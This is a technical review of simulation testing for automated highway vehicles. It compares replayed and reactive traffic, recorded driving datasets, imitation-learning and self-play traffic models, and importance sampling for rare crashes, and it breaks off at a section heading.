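Of the three settings, replay works best on an open highway over a few seconds. An automated vehicle seldom slows by 5.6 metres per second there without a good reason, whereas city driving involves frequent stops. Suppose the human driver went through an amber light at 10 metres per second, but the vehicle under test brakes for it at 3 metres per second squared. A replayed follower 15 metres behind hits it after 3.2 seconds, just before it stops. On the open highway, the same braking would close only a third of the 45-metre gap in that time.

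Longer scenes reduce this advantage. If the human drove 1 metre per second over the speed limit and the vehicle under test keeps to the limit, a 45-metre gap behind it closes in 45 seconds. That is long enough for an eight-second scene, but not for one truck overtaking another, which can easily take a minute and a half.

Lane changes in front of faster traffic are a more serious problem. Suppose a truck under test, travelling at 90 km/h, moves out to overtake 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 120 km/h. The car's driver could avoid a collision by braking at 0.7 metres per second squared after a one-second reaction. In a replay, the car holds its speed and hits the truck after 7.2 seconds. Unless the truck's human driver pulled out at almost the same moment in the recording, an ordinary manoeuvre will count as a collision in the test.

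Replay also works poorly in traffic jams, because small differences in driving style soon matter. If the human driver left 10 metres to the car ahead and the vehicle under test keeps 20, it has to drop back by 10 metres, which is the whole gap to the follower in the table. A cautious vehicle could therefore do worse in the test than one that follows closely.

Replay causes false collisions on highways too, but they are not worse in every kind of highway traffic. By these calculations, replay works best for short scenes of steady driving on an open highway, and worst for long scenes, jams, dense merges and lane changes ahead of faster vehicles.

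### What the recordings contain

Even a perfect method of making recorded vehicles react would not supply events the cameras missed. *Apollo World* gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The oncoming car may slow down or continue, and the turning vehicle may go or wait, but a recording shows only one of these outcomes. Likewise, a recorded merge shows one driver yielding to another, but not what would have happened if the merging driver had hesitated.

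Researchers studying highway traffic often use four public collections of vehicle movements filmed from above. The oldest, NGSIM, dates from 2005 and 2006. Its highway part covers 45 minutes of traffic at each of two sites in California, on 500 to 640 metres of road. It contains 9,206 vehicles, which averaged only 29 km/h.

NGSIM's errors also cause problems in replay. Krajewski and colleagues found that the outlines in the data rarely match the vehicles and sometimes contain only road. The data may also assign two cars travelling side by side to the same lane, so they appear to collide. A simulator that replays such a scene uncorrected will show background vehicles driving through one another.

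The German highD collection, by Krajewski and colleagues, is larger and more accurate. It contains 16.5 hours of drone video from six sites near Cologne, where 110,000 vehicles drove a total of 45,000 kilometres at an average of about 100 km/h. But the drone flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm, so the collection has no driving in rain, in strong wind or at night.

The 420-metre stretches of road also cut off many manoeuvres. The drone recorded more than 11,000 lane changes, but only 5,600 took place entirely within view. I-24 MOTION covers a much longer stretch of road, but its vehicle positions are less accurate.

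Neither NGSIM nor highD has many merges. To fill this gap, *The exiD Dataset*, by Moers, Vater and colleagues, presents recordings of German highways where vehicles interact more closely. The dataset has 92 recordings, with more than 16 hours of traffic at seven motorway entries and exits, according to *exiD (LevelX)*, a documentation page for the driving-simulation library Tactics2D. Four of the sites have no speed limit, two have a limit of 100 km/h, and one has a limit of 120 km/h. This range makes the dataset useful for studying merges into fast traffic, which NGSIM does not include.

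The fourth collection, *CitySim* (Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023), covers both cities and highways. It contains 19 hours of drone video from 12 sites. Four of the sites are on highways or similar roads, and they account for five of those hours. The researchers joined the video from several drones to cover longer stretches of road. They deliberately chose busy sites, including a weaving section, where vehicles joining the road cross the paths of vehicles about to leave it.

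### How many cut-ins did the cameras catch?

Zheng and colleagues counted cut-ins in three of the collections, using two of their own highway sites for CitySim:

| Collection | Hours of video | Cut-ins | Cut-ins per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 1.5 | 2,907 | 1,900 |
| highD | 16.5 | 5,468 | 330 |
| CitySim (two sites) | 3 | 8,873 | 3,000 |

NGSIM has almost six times as many cut-ins per hour as highD, although highD has more in total. NGSIM's roads have five or six lanes in each direction, compared with two or three in highD, and its traffic is denser. None of these rates is a safe estimate for highways in general. CitySim's is the least safe because its makers looked for places where vehicles interact a lot.

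The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as a cut-in. Zheng and colleagues seem to include nearly every lane change on the main road except those made to join or leave it, since their total for highD is close to that dataset's 5,600 complete lane changes. Krajewski and colleagues extracted only 850 cut-ins from highD, about one for every 53 kilometres driven. They looked at lane changes from the right as the driver behind in the new lane would experience them.

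Most of these cut-ins were probably harmless. Zheng and colleagues compared severity in CitySim and highD using events in which the time to collision (TTC) fell below five seconds. Both CitySim sites had more of these events than highD between the vehicle changing lanes and its new follower. Zheng and colleagues left out NGSIM because its position errors produce false TTC values.

A five-second limit also counts mild cut-ins, though. If a car cuts in 20 metres ahead and the gap closes at 5 metres per second, the TTC is four seconds, but the driver behind needs to brake only gently. CitySim probably contains more dangerous cut-ins than highD, but this comparison does not show how many came close to a crash.

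How researchers measure distance can also change the result. At one city intersection, Zheng and colleagues found 204 conflicts with a post-encroachment time (PET) below one second when they used the vehicles' outlines, but only 36 with centre points. On a highway, measuring between centres would overstate the gap between a five-metre car and a 16-metre truck by 10.5 metres.

A few hundred cut-ins are also too few to cover all the important combinations of conditions. If a tester sorts highD's 850 cut-ins by five ranges of gap, five of closing speed and four of sideways speed, the 100 combinations average 8.5 cut-ins each. Most real cut-ins are mild, so the combinations with a small gap, a high closing speed and a high sideways speed may well have none.

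Rarer events are likely to be missing altogether. A 45,000-kilometre collection has a 64% chance of not containing an event that happens on average once in 100,000 kilometres. The chance is higher for a crash, since the average driver covers much more than 100,000 kilometres between crashes.

### Why testers still use recordings

A recording is a good source of starting scenes. In real traffic, speeds, gaps and vehicle types fit together because each driver has adjusted to the others. If a simulator placed vehicles at random, it might put a fast car five metres behind a slow truck and begin the test with an unavoidable crash. Liu and colleagues therefore start their simulations from recorded scenes and use a model to simulate what happens next.

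Recorded vehicles also drive plausibly when nothing disturbs them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, replayed vehicles were off the road 0.18% of the time, compared with at least 0.61% for the learned models. Even so, about 2% of background vehicles collided with one another in the replay. Real vehicles rarely collide, so most of these collisions must come from errors in the recorded positions or sizes.

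Replay may still be good enough to compare planners. Li and colleagues' four planners ranked in the same order under replayed and reactive traffic, although the differences between adjacent ranks were too small to be reliable. Replay is also exact as long as the vehicle under test does what the human driver did. A tester could therefore accept replay results only while the vehicle is close to its recorded position, and use reactive traffic after that.

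A simpler remedy is to ignore every collision in which a replayed vehicle hits the vehicle under test from behind. This would remove most of the false collisions, but it would also hide a real fault. Braking hard for no reason is dangerous on a highway, and in a test it would show up as rear-end collisions.

Recordings can also supply statistics. Krajewski and colleagues describe each lane change with five numbers: its duration, and the vehicle's speed and distance from the lane marking at both the start and the end. A tester can use the frequency of each combination to choose new lane changes and decide how much weight to give each one. But the method uses the same smooth, symmetrical curve for every lane change, so it loses abrupt or hesitant movements from the recording.

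Another option is to mix replayed and reactive vehicles in the same scene. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* trained the same driving model in three kinds of simulated traffic based on nuScenes: fully replayed, fully reactive, and half of each. The researchers measured how often each version collided in six-second runs, with replanning intervals ranging from half a second to six seconds.

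| Time between plans | Trained with replay | Trained with reactive traffic | Trained with a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 s | 2.96% | 2.89% | 2.90% |
| 3.0 s | 2.59% | 2.51% | 2.49% |
| 2.0 s | 2.38% | 2.24% | 2.18% |
| 1.5 s | 2.31% | 2.13% | 2.06% |
| 1.0 s | 2.24% | 2.10% | 2.00% |
| 0.5 s | 3.08% | 3.35% | 3.10% |

Training with the mixture led to the fewest collisions at four of the six intervals. Training with reactive traffic helped most in the first second of a run, when it reduced collisions by more than 23% compared with replay. In the last two seconds, replay training did better. The researchers suggest that their simulated drivers became passive or drifted off course after a few seconds, while the replayed ones kept driving assertively.

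The mixture's advantage is small. At one-second intervals, its collision rate was 2.00%, compared with 2.10% for fully reactive traffic, and each figure varied by about 0.15 percentage points between runs. The researchers also tested every version in replayed traffic, so the experiment does not show which kind of training would work best among drivers who react.

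## Which models can produce highway traffic that reacts?

Rules, imitation learning and self-play can all produce highway traffic that reacts, but they differ in coverage, control and closed-loop realism, the three requirements that Qiu and colleagues set for a highway simulator. Rule-based vehicles are easy to control but do not drive much like people. Imitation learning comes closest to recorded driving but gives testers little control over what the vehicles do. Self-play offers broad coverage and good control, but the method itself does not make the vehicles drive like humans.

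### Rules, and an attempt to correct them

A rule-based driver usually uses the IDM to control speed and MOBIL to decide when to change lanes. It works at any speed, including speeds missing from the recordings, and a tester can make it more aggressive by shortening its desired headway.

The weakness of the IDM and MOBIL driver models is realism. In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues (2024) ran them on scenes from exiD, a set of recordings of German motorway ramps. Over five seconds, the simulated vehicles were on average 5.31 metres from where the real ones had been.

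Rule-based traffic can also resemble a recording at first and then drift away from it. *REARL* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to correct the drift while the simulation runs. The researchers cut the German highD recordings into 741 one-minute scenes and chose 15 typical ones. During a run with ten vehicles, their program finds the typical scene that best matches the simulation so far. It then compares the vehicles' speeds over the last five seconds, and the average distance between them, with that scene. If either differs too much, the language model receives a description of the road, the nearby vehicles and the matching recorded moment, and picks an action such as a lane change. If its answer is invalid, the rules decide instead.

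| Measure | Rules alone | REARL |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from recorded speeds (0 = identical, 1 = no overlap) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Error in average distance between vehicles | 90% | 84% |
| Average time headway | 7.7 s | 22.9 s |
| Lane changes per vehicle per second | 0.008 | 0.071 |
| Computing time for ten decisions | Under 1 ms | 86 s |

The improvements in speed and spacing are small, and making them seems to have pushed lane changes and headway further from reality. Vehicles in the highD recordings made 0.10 lane changes each in about 13.6 seconds on camera, or roughly 0.007 per second. The rules alone nearly match that rate, while REARL's is ten times too high. A headway of 22.9 seconds is also implausible, because at 25 metres per second it means a gap of 570 metres, which is longer than the stretches of road in the recordings. Bi and colleagues nevertheless treat both changes as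 good signs, interpreting the longer headway as more cautious driving and the extra lane changes as a more natural style.

### How small errors compound

In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the driving model predicts a driver's next movement from a recorded situation and learns from the difference between its prediction and what the driver did. Every training example therefore starts from a position that a human driver reached, whereas each step of a simulation starts from wherever the model's last action left the vehicle.

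Human drivers on a highway spend nearly all their time close to the middle of a lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car half a metre over the line or of how it gets back. If a simulated car drifts there, the model has little data to base its next move on, and a bad move takes the car further from the situations the model was trained on.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each step of making an error from which it never recovers. It will drive wrongly for about 5 steps on average in a ten-second run of 100 steps, and for about 19 in a run of 200 steps, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. If the model could recover from each error in one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

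Other vehicles make this worse, because a car that drifts out of its lane also puts its neighbours in an unfamiliar situation. If each of the 26 vehicles in a scene has the same 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step, there is a 93% chance that at least one does so within 100 steps.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

The remedy is to let the model drive for many steps during training, so that the training includes the situations its own errors create. In 2024, Bitzer and colleagues at Bosch compared several ways of doing this for highway traffic. They used the same kind of neural network for each and 5,750 ten-second clips from exiD. Each test scene had about 26 controlled vehicles.

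In differentiable simulation, the model drives for the whole clip. The program measures how far each vehicle is from its recorded position at every step and traces each error back to the earlier actions that caused it. In adversarial training, a second network learns to tell simulated traffic from recorded traffic, and the driving model learns to produce traffic that the second network classifies as recorded. The researchers also tried penalizing collisions.

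| Method | Vehicles that collided | Time off the road | ADE over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with MOBIL | 0.80% | 0% | 5.31 m |
| Behavioural cloning | 3.10% | 4.36% | 4.15 m |
| Differentiable simulation | 0.51% | 0.68% | 1.25 m |
| Differentiable simulation and adversarial training | 0.39% | 0.59% | 0.93 m |
| The same, with a collision penalty | 0.17% | 2.28% | 1.47 m |

Closed-loop training in the differentiable simulation started from the cloned model in the table and cut its ADE from 4.15 to 1.25 metres. Another version of cloning reached 2.22 metres. Training all the vehicles together also helped. The best combination collided in 0.39% of cases, compared with 0.65% when the researchers trained one vehicle at a time among replayed ones.

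The collision penalty more than halved collisions, but it also made the vehicles behave less like human drivers. They spent almost four times as long off the road, and their speeds and accelerations matched the recordings less well.

Even the best of these models collided far too often. At 100 km/h a vehicle covers about 280 metres in a ten-second clip, so a collision rate of 0.39% per clip means roughly one collision every 70 kilometres. Real drivers go well over 100,000 kilometres between crashes. This matters to testers because, as Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, if one scene in ten contains unintended behaviour, engineers must spend a lot of time separating real failures of the driving software from faults in the simulated traffic.

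The comparison also used training and test clips from the same seven sites, so the results do not show how the models would drive on an unfamiliar road. Its simulation took only two steps per second, so the half-second that can decide the outcome of a close cut-in is a single step.

### A generative model of Interstate 24

More recent imitation models are designed like language models. In 2025 Jayawardana and colleagues trained one called SMART on about 570,000 nine-second scenes from the cameras on Interstate 24. SMART has a vocabulary of 512 short movements. At each step it gives every movement a probability, based on the vehicle's last second of driving, the vehicles around it and the map, then draws one. Repeated runs from the same start therefore differ, as they would with real drivers.

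The camera data contain jittery positions and broken paths, and a model trained to match them exactly will learn the errors too. Ordinary training pushes the model to give the recorded movement a probability of 100%. The researchers instead used label smoothing, setting a target of about 90% for the recorded movement and spreading the rest evenly over the vocabulary, so a wrong recording does less harm. This cut the displacement error from 2.01 to 1.34 metres.

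They scored the results with a self-driving research benchmark that estimates how probable the real traffic would be if the simulation were accurate. Higher scores are better.

| Score | Constant speed | IDM | SMART with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall realism | 0.689 | 0.700 | 0.792 |
| Speed and acceleration | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.741 |
| Interaction between vehicles | 0.790 | 0.819 | 0.830 |
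| Position on the road | 0.543 | 0.537 | 0.773 |

SMART's overall lead comes almost entirely from keeping vehicles in plausible positions on the road. On interaction between vehicles, which matters most in reactive traffic, it scores only 0.011 higher than the IDM. It does slightly worse on speed and acceleration, where even a model that never changes speed does better. An eight-second simulation may be too short for bad car-following to show.

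SMART also gives a tester little control. The tester can't request a cut-in 20 metres ahead, so they would have to run the model many times until a suitable one occurred. A good match with recordings does not show how the simulated drivers would react to an automated vehicle that does something no recorded driver did, and errors could start to compound at that point.

### Self-play on city streets

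A self-play model trains entirely in closed loop, so it learns from its own mistakes from the start. Much of the early work was on city driving. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a model on scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, but used the recordings only for the map, each vehicle's starting position and its goal, the place the real driver had reached nine seconds later. The reward was plus 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.75 for a collision and minus 0.75 for leaving the road.

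In 10,000 new scenes, 99.8% of vehicles reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. For comparison, the researchers cite two leading imitation models that had collisions in 5 to 6% of scenes.

Parts of this design suit a city better than a highway. The model's input covers only vehicles and road within 50 metres, about half the stopping distance of a car travelling at 30 metres per second.

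Coarse steering is also a problem. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained self-play vehicles on a map of Tartu, Estonia, in a simulator that offers a fixed list of steering angles. The standard list contained only sharp angles, and the vehicles struggled to stay aligned with the road until the researchers added smaller ones. The smallest nonzero angle on the new list was 2°, which at 30 metres per second would still require more grip than most tyres have.

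Their experiment also shows that vehicles trained by self-play can learn to exploit gaps in the reward. The vehicles received a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own side of the road, so some learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Highways have no traffic lights, but any gap in the reward can lead to the same kind of exploit.

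### How PHASE trains its drivers

Qiu and colleagues designed PHASE for highways. One small network, with 670,000 adjustable values, drives every vehicle in the scene. Training works as follows:

1. **Build a scene.** For each of 22 US highway maps, the program marks points one metre apart along the lanes and searches for places that a vehicle could reach from each one, 50 to 130 metres further on and up to three lanes across. It then places cars and trucks at random starting points, without overlaps. No recorded driving goes into the scene.
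2. **Give each vehicle a goal and a context.** The goal is a position on the road. The context consists of a target speed between 0 and 40 metres per second, the vehicle's type and size, and a number between 0.1 and 1 that limits how strongly it can change its acceleration.
3. **Drive.** At each step, the network receives the vehicle's own state and recent controls, the 16 nearest vehicles and the shape of the road. It chooses how quickly to change the acceleration and the steering angle. Because these changes add up over several steps, the vehicle can reach steering angles between the fixed choices of a coarse list.
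4. **Remove vehicles that cannot succeed.** If a vehicle's goal is now behind it, the program ends its run with a penalty that grows with the distance to the goal. Otherwise, a vehicle in the wrong lane might learn to swerve across at the last moment.
5. **Assign blame for collisions.** Only the vehicle at fault receives a penalty. In most cases this is the one behind. If neither is clearly behind the other, both receive it.
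6. **Update the network** and repeat, for three billion steps in all.

The tester can control the traffic directly through the context. Qiu and colleagues show runs with identical starting positions in which the same vehicle overtakes another or falls behind it, depending on the context. To stage a cut-in, a tester could give a truck a goal in the next lane, just ahead of the vehicle under test. The goal sets where the truck should end up but not the gap at which it crosses the lane line, so the tester would still have to try several settings to get a particular gap.

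Training becomes stricter as it goes on. At first, vehicles earn a reward for any progress towards the goal, which helps a beginner that crashes constantly. That reward gradually fades to zero, while the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road rise to 2.7 times their starting values. The goal itself also becomes harder to earn. By the end, a vehicle that arrives at the wrong speed receives only a tenth of the full reward, and one that arrives at the wrong speed and the wrong angle receives a hundredth. This gradual tightening is called a curriculum. A second curriculum makes the scenes denser and adds more lane changes:

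| Average starting speed | Vehicles per scene, early | Vehicles per scene, late |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 m/s | 176 | 200 |
| 15.0 m/s | 80 | 120 |
| 23.3 m/s | 48 | 80 |
| 31.6 m/s | 16 | 32 |

PHASE divides each scene's contribution to training by its number of vehicles, so that a nearly empty highway counts as much as a jam. Without this adjustment, the network would mostly learn to drive in slow traffic, because a scene with 176 vehicles produces 11 times as much experience as one with 16.

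The blame rule can fault the wrong driver when a car cuts in on a highway. If a car moves into a gap three metres ahead of a much faster vehicle that cannot brake in time, the rule blames the vehicle behind, and the car that cut in receives no penalty. Self-play could therefore teach drivers to cut in too closely, and teach those behind to leave room for them in advance. Qiu and colleagues say the rule is important for stable training, but they do not report results without it or examine how closely their vehicles cut in.

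### The test on German ramps

The researchers tested PHASE on 512 ten-second scenes from exiD, each with at least one lane change, on roads it had never trained on. They also tested versions of PHASE trained without some of its methods, and the city method of Cornelisse and colleagues, retrained on PHASE's synthetic highway scenes. Success meant reaching the goal without causing a collision with another vehicle.

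| Version | Success | Collisions with vehicles | Collisions with road edge | ADE over 5 s | FDE over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHASE | 96.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.44 m | 5.25 m |
| With a standard training algorithm | 91.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 2.12 m | 4.97 m |
| Without reweighting | 87.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 2.54 m | 7.00 m |
| Without curricula | 83.9% | 2.3% | 7.8% | 2.86 m | 8.08 m |
| City method | 26.6% | 19.5% | 24.7% | 6.57 m | 12.07 m |
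| City method with PHASE's network | 43.7% | 31.2% | 29.5% | 7.62 m | 17.21 m |

PHASE normally uses a training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the network's behaviour, which helps when the curricula change the task. The version trained with a standard algorithm had four times as many collisions between vehicles but stayed closer to the recorded paths, with an ADE of 2.12 metres instead of 2.44. That difference is small compared with the spread in the results, but it is a reminder that success doesn't guarantee human-like driving. A vehicle could brake too late or change lanes too abruptly and still count as a success.

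The curricula seem to matter most for staying on the road, and reweighting for avoiding other vehicles. No such results exist for early termination or the blame rule, so their contributions are unknown.

In PHASE, 0.7% of vehicles collide within ten seconds, which is equivalent to a collision about every 40 kilometres for a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h. That is no better than the imitation models of Bitzer and colleagues, whose best ADE on exiD was also much lower than PHASE's, at 0.93 metres. The comparison is rough, because the test scenes differed and the imitation models had trained on recordings from the same sites. On the other hand, PHASE's vehicles were given goals. If each goal was the place the real driver reached, PHASE had information about the route that the imitation models lacked.

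Ten-second scenes also leave out slow truck overtaking and traffic waves. Trucks are a large part of the argument for PHASE, but there are no separate results for them.

### Does self-play drive like people?

Qiu and colleagues compared PHASE with the IDM using 33,398 vehicle paths from real highways. They used a network built to predict traffic to turn each real and simulated path into a list of numbers, then measured how far each model's set of lists was from the real set. PHASE had a Fréchet distance of 5.52 and the IDM 6.35, where lower is better. On a second measure, PHASE scored 20% lower than the IDM.

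This is a modest gain over a formula published in 2000, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two sets of real recordings would be. PHASE would be close to perfect if that figure were 5, but both models would be poor if it were 0.5. The researchers did not include an imitation model, a stronger rival than the IDM. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the recordings are proprietary, and most of the researchers work for PlusAI, which stands to gain from a good result.

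Self-play alone may not produce human-like driving, because vehicles that train only with copies of themselves can settle on habits that work among the copies but that people do not share. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes one way to address this, which is to penalise vehicles during self-play for straying from recorded human behaviour.

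In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) try to solve the problem without human examples. Their simulator, from the company Applied Intuition, mixes the self-play vehicles with IDM drivers, parked cars, crashed vehicles and roadworks, so the model has to handle traffic that doesn't drive as it does. The simulator also varies the vehicles' capabilities and the weight each one gives to comfort, progress or collisions. Trucks have their own equations of motion, which include the sideways forces on the tyres.

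On a benchmark of recorded Waymo scenes, the results show what self-play gains and loses compared with a leading imitation model:

| Measure | TerraZero | Imitation model (CAT-K) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Overall realism | 0.740 | 0.766 |
| Speed and acceleration | 0.412 | 0.490 |
| Interaction between vehicles | 0.797 | 0.792 |
| Displacement error, best of 32 runs | 6.07 m | 1.47 m |

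TerraZero's vehicles collide a tenth as often and interact about as realistically, but they speed up and slow down less like human drivers and end up much further from where the real drivers went. Self-play looks better for tests in which background vehicles only need to avoid hitting each other, while imitation looks better for tests that depend on how sharply a human would brake.

### What the city method's failure shows

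In the PHASE experiment, the city method had a success rate of 26.6% on the highway, although 99.8% of its vehicles had reached their goals in the city. Both methods in the experiment trained on the same synthetic highway scenes, and the researchers tuned the settings of each automatically. The model tested on the highway had never driven in a city, so the failure was in transferring the training method, not a trained model.

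Using a simple reward and treating every vehicle's experience equally was enough for nine-second city scenes, but not for highway scenes that ranged from 200 slow vehicles to a handful of fast ones. The network was only part of the problem, because giving the city method PHASE's network raised its success rate by 17 percentage points but also increased its collisions.

The difference between the two sets of training scenes may matter as much as the difference between the roads. In the city experiment, every start and goal came from a real drive, so a human driver had already reached each goal in time. In the synthetic highway scenes, there is no guarantee that every vehicle can do so, because two vehicles' goals may bring them into conflict. Qiu and colleagues also built these highway scenes and designed PHASE to handle them, which gave it an advantage over a method designed for a different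 purpose.

TerraZero suggests that self-play can transfer well between places if the training is varied enough. Wu and colleagues trained one model on five synthetic towns and tested it on recorded traffic from Waymo's collection and four other cities. Its average realism was 0.720, compared with 0.731 for a model trained on Waymo's maps. The training maps included some highway merges, but scenes around intersections dominated, and there is no separate score for highways. Like the city method, the model receives information about other vehicles only within 50 metres.

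The published results cover only highways. A fairer experiment would train PHASE and the city method on both kinds of road and test each on both. If PHASE did well on both, that would suggest its training methods are better. If each method did well only on the roads it was designed for, that would suggest highways are different from cities but not necessarily harder.

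## How can a test include dangerous events that almost never happen?

If simulated drivers behaved exactly like real ones, they would crash just as rarely, and nearly all of the simulation would be uneventful driving. Testers therefore make dangerous events common in the simulator, then correct the results for how rare those events are on the road. The correction is only as accurate as the tester's estimate of how ordinary drivers behave.

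### How many miles would a road test need?

If a vehicle drives N miles without a fatal crash, a tester can be 95% confident that its true fatal-crash rate is below 3 ÷ N per mile. This "rule of three" works because, if an event happens r times per mile on average, the chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−r × N), which falls to 5% when r × N is about 3.

NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. To show that its rate is no higher, an automated vehicle would have to drive about 252 million miles (406 million kilometres) without a death. This calculation assumes that each death is a separate event, but some crashes kill several people. Based on the year's 36,297 fatal crashes instead, the distance is about 273 million miles.

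Highways need more miles because they are safer. AASHTO Journal's *TRIP Examines Benefits, Needs of U.S. Highway System* reports separate 2024 death rates for interstates, the main US long-distance highways, and for all other roads:

| Roads | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interstates | 0.57 | 526 million |
| All other roads | 1.39 | 216 million |

The rates come from TRIP, a transport research group. TRIP's *America's Interstate Highway System at 70* (2026) puts the interstates' share of travel at 24%, close to the "more than one-quarter" that FHWA's *State of Highway System* gives for 2022. Together, the rates and the travel share imply that interstates account for 11 to 12% of deaths. A mile on an interstate is therefore about 40% as deadly as a mile elsewhere, so a test there needs 2.4 times as many miles.

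Interstate testing requires more miles, but not necessarily more time. Driving 526 million interstate miles at an average of 60 mph takes 8.8 million hours, while driving 216 million miles on other roads at 25 mph takes 8.6 million. The computation a simulation needs depends on the time it covers and the number of vehicles in it, so the extra miles add less computation than the difference in mileage suggests.

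The test is also hard to pass. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of completing the required distance without a death, one twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need more than five years to cover the interstate distance, and might have to start again after a major software change.

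Pierre Kreitmann, Waymo's principal software engineer, said that critical events happen less often on freeways, so there are fewer opportunities to expose the driving system to them and prove how it performs. CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* quotes his comments from a TechCrunch report.

Testers can stage dangerous events that rarely happen. Government Technology's *Waymo Expands Robotaxis to Bay Area Interstates, Airports* describes how Waymo set up an overturned car and a motorcyclist riding between lanes at a closed testing facility. Kreitmann said the company also replays such events repeatedly in simulation, changing different variables. These tests can show whether a vehicle copes with an overturned car, but they can't measure how often it would crash per million miles because the tester decides how often the overturned car appears.

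### Importance sampling with numbers

Importance sampling turns staged events back into a real-world rate. The tester makes a rare event more frequent and gives each run a weight:

weight = probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the test

Suppose another driver makes a dangerous cut-in during one run in 10,000, and the vehicle under test crashes in 10% of those runs and in no others. The true crash rate is one in 100,000 runs, so a tester who simulated ordinary traffic would need five million runs to see about 50 crashes. If the tester instead makes the dangerous cut-in happen half the time, 1,000 runs are enough:

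| | Dangerous cut-in | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in real traffic | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Probability in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Runs | 500 | 500 |
| Crashes | 50 | 0 |
| Crashes × weight | 0.01 | 0 |

Dividing the weighted total of 0.01 by 1,000 runs gives the true rate of one crash in 100,000, with one 5,000th as many runs.

The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the vehicle under test also has a fault that makes it crash in ordinary driving once in 100,000 runs, which doubles the true crash rate. The 500 ordinary runs have only a 0.5% chance of revealing the fault. The other 99.5% of the time, the tester reports half the true rate. If the fault does appear, that one crash, with its weight of 2, raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that these errors average out over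 many repeats of the whole test, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get a figure that is too low.

Faults in ordinary driving may be common. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. The paper therefore proposes a test of basic driving skills in addition to the one that uses importance sampling.

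### One dangerous driver at a time

Real traffic involves many drivers who each make many decisions, and the weights of all the altered decisions in a run multiply. Suppose a tester alters 100 decisions slightly, so that each has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1. A run with 60 of the higher weights then counts 55 times as much as a run with 40 of them. A few runs with high weights dominate the result, and altering the decisions no longer reduces the testing needed.

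In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues at the University of Michigan avoid this problem by altering very few of the simulated drivers' decisions. They start by simulating ordinary traffic. From highway recordings made by instrumented cars, they kept those made in dry daylight at 20 to 40 metres per second, which contained about 14,000 lane changes. Once a second, each simulated driver takes one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. The simulator picks each action as often as real drivers did in similar situations.

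The program then adds danger in four steps:

1. **Score every action.** For each nearby vehicle, the program multiplies the probability that a real driver would take an action by the chance that the action would lead to a crash with the vehicle under test. It estimates that chance with a stand-in for the vehicle under test, which drives by the IDM and a version of MOBIL with some randomness.
2. **Pick one vehicle.** The program adds up the scores for each vehicle and selects the one with the highest total. If every total is zero, all vehicles drive normally.
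3. **Draw its action.** With a probability of, say, 50%, the selected vehicle acts as an ordinary driver would. Otherwise, the program chooses among the dangerous actions in proportion to their scores.
4. **Record the weight.** At the end of the run, the program multiplies the weights of all the altered moments.

Suppose the selected driver has two dangerous options, a cut-in and a sudden slowdown:

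| Action | Probability for a real driver | Chance of a crash | Score | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.334 | 0.003 |
| Sudden slowdown | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.168 | 0.012 |
| Anything else | 0.997 | 0 | 0 | 0.499 | 2 |

The cut-in becomes more than 300 times as frequent, so each crash that follows it counts as 0.003 of a crash. Half the draws are left to ordinary behaviour so that every action a real driver might take can still occur in the test. Weighting cannot correct for a dangerous action that has zero probability in the test.

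Feng and colleagues tested two simple driving models on 400-metre stretches of simulated highway. One used the IDM and MOBIL, and they trained the other with reinforcement learning. The program altered only about six decisions per mile, less than 2% of those made by nearby vehicles. This reduced the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% from 43.9 million to 87,400 for the IDM vehicle (about 500-fold), and from 141 million to 23,200 for the trained vehicle (about 6,000-fold). The stand-in resembled the IDM vehicle much more closely than the trained one, so the method evidently doesn't need a close copy of the vehicle under test.

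The weighted results also matched those of ordinary simulation for each of five crash types. By these estimates, the IDM vehicle crashed once in 513,000 miles and the trained vehicle once in 1.54 million, compared with once in 479,000 miles for US drivers on highways. The two simulated rates are weak evidence about commercial vehicles, because the models received exact positions and speeds and did not have to interpret images.

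### Training the traffic to find weaknesses

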